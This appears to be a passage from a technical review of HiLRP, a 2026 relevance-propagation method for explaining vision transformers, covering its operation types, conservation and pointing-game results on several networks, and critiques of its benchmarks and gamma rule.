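Newer vision transformers add further operations. Swin computes attention within small windows and later merges neighbouring patches. PVT shrinks the grid of keys and values before attention. MaxViT alternates between local and global attention, and EfficientViT replaces the softmax with a cheaper product that has its own denominator. In September 2026, Nishankar, Sanjeewani and colleagues (2026), in *HiLRP*, proposed to cover all of them by sorting operations into four types:

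| Operation | Example | Treatment of relevance |
|---|---|---|
| Linear map | Convolution, merging of patches | γ-rule |
| Product of two activations | Attention weights times values | One factor held fixed |
| Normalization or gate | Layer normalization, softmax | Denominator or gate held fixed |
| Rearrangement | Dividing tokens into windows | Values return to their old positions |

If each step conserves relevance, any sequence of steps does too. An engineer therefore only has to assign each layer of a new network to one of the four types. For example, merging four patches joins their tokens into one long vector and applies a linear map, so it needs no separate rule.

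HiLRP holds the attention weights fixed, following Ali and colleagues. In an ablation, this kept 0.82 of the relevance, while AttnLRP's softmax rule kept 0.29. Nishankar and colleagues conclude that AttnLRP's rule produces a sharpened picture rather than a true division of the score. But on ViT-B, that rule located objects better, even though its conservation error was more than twice as large. Part of the loss is also intentional, because AttnLRP assigns that relevance to a bias.

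### Good locations with meaningless totals

Nishankar and colleagues compared HiLRP with 14 other methods on 10 architectures, but did not run HiLRP on the two that were convolutional networks. For five of the newer transformers, they also checked the ratio of the total relevance at the pixels to the class score. The "naive" version applies AttnLRP where it has a rule and uses the ordinary gradient elsewhere. The pointing score is the success rate in the pointing game on 100 images.

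| Network | Naive total | Naive pointing | HiLRP total | HiLRP pointing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Swin-B | 3.08 | 0.98 | 0.77 | 0.96 |
| PVT-v2 | 0.00 | 0.80 | 0.38 | 0.98 |
| EfficientViT-B1 | 0.00 | 0.84 | 0.13 | 0.96 |
| EfficientViT-B2 | 0.00 | 0.93 | 0.35 | 0.97 |
| MaxViT-S | 0.00 | 0.89 | 0.16 | 0.96 |

The zeros match the algebraic result for a normalization layer with an ordinary gradient. It is easy to overlook that a layer still uses this gradient, because some normalization layers in a popular model library are special versions of a standard layer, and a rule attached to the standard layer doesn't apply to them. HiLRP includes a check that stops the program if it finds such a layer.

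A map that sums to zero still has a most relevant pixel, so a localization test can't reveal that the total is wrong. On Swin, the map with three times the correct total scored slightly higher than HiLRP's, though the gap of 0.02 amounts to only two photographs.

HiLRP's final maps for EfficientViT-B1 and MaxViT account for only 13% and 16% of the score, less than the 29% for which Nishankar and colleagues criticize AttnLRP's softmax rule. They attribute HiLRP's shortfall to the γ-rule in the first layers and claim exact conservation only for tokens. Readers therefore can't treat the pixel values as a full division of the score.

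The photographs also make high pointing scores easy to get, because most objects are large and central. A fixed bright spot in the middle of the image beat every real method on two other localization measures. *Does Explainability Transfer?* (Nishankar, Pathirana and colleagues, 2026), an earlier benchmark by some of the same researchers, used pixel masks as well as bounding boxes and found that much of Grad-CAM's apparent advantage came from scores saturating in this way. It treated AttnLRP as undefined on every transformer except ViT-B/16. The naive results above are therefore evidence against applying AttnLRP to models its rules don't cover, not against the method as published.

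Nishankar and colleagues also compared maps for 50 images with estimated Shapley values for image segments. On EfficientViT-B2, HiLRP's rank correlation with these values was 0.42 and Grad-CAM's was 0.08. On Swin-T and PVT-v2, the two methods differed only within the margin of error. The comparison left out naive AttnLRP, so it doesn't show whether restoring the total made the maps agree better with the Shapley values.

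They dismiss a common faithfulness measure, the correlation between the relevance of masked pixels and the change in output, because its averages ranged only from −0.07 to 0.09 while scores for single images varied by about 0.23. This comparison overstates the case, because the uncertainty of an average over 100 images is only about a tenth of that spread, or 0.023. The measure may therefore separate some methods, but the differences are too small to be of much practical use.

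### Where HiLRP stops working

MobileViT-v2 mixes convolutions with attention and normalizes each image's whole feature map at once. Every position depends on every other through the shared mean, so relevance spreads across the image. Nishankar and colleagues tried holding the mean fixed, but localization got worse and conservation did not improve. They left the network out of their conservation results. On MobileViT-v2, HiLRP's pointing score was 0.86, compared with 1.00 for Grad-CAM.

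HiLRP's lowest score, however, was 0.70 on the original ViT-B, where eight of the 14 other methods did better. Its improved coverage of newer designs is clearer than any improvement in explaining the standard one.

The choice of γ also matters. HiLRP uses γ = 0.25 in most layers and 0.05 in EfficientViT's convolutions. The paper first states that conservation holds for every γ, but its limitations section reports that relevance on EfficientViT-B2 grew sharply as γ approached zero. The printed formula may be part of the problem. It strengthens positive weights, whereas AttnLRP's version strengthens contributions according to their sign. The two formulas give the same result after a ReLU, where no input is negative, but a transformer's tokens contain negative values. If two inputs of 3 and −2.9 both have a weight of 1, HiLRP's formula splits a relevance of 1 into about 30 and −29, whatever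 the value of γ.

Nishankar and colleagues also tried to test class sensitivity with photographs the networks had misclassified. In most of these, the correct and predicted classes were two labels for the same object, so a good map could look the same for both. A harder test would use photographs with several objects, like those of a zebra and an elephant that exposed the problem in VGG-16.
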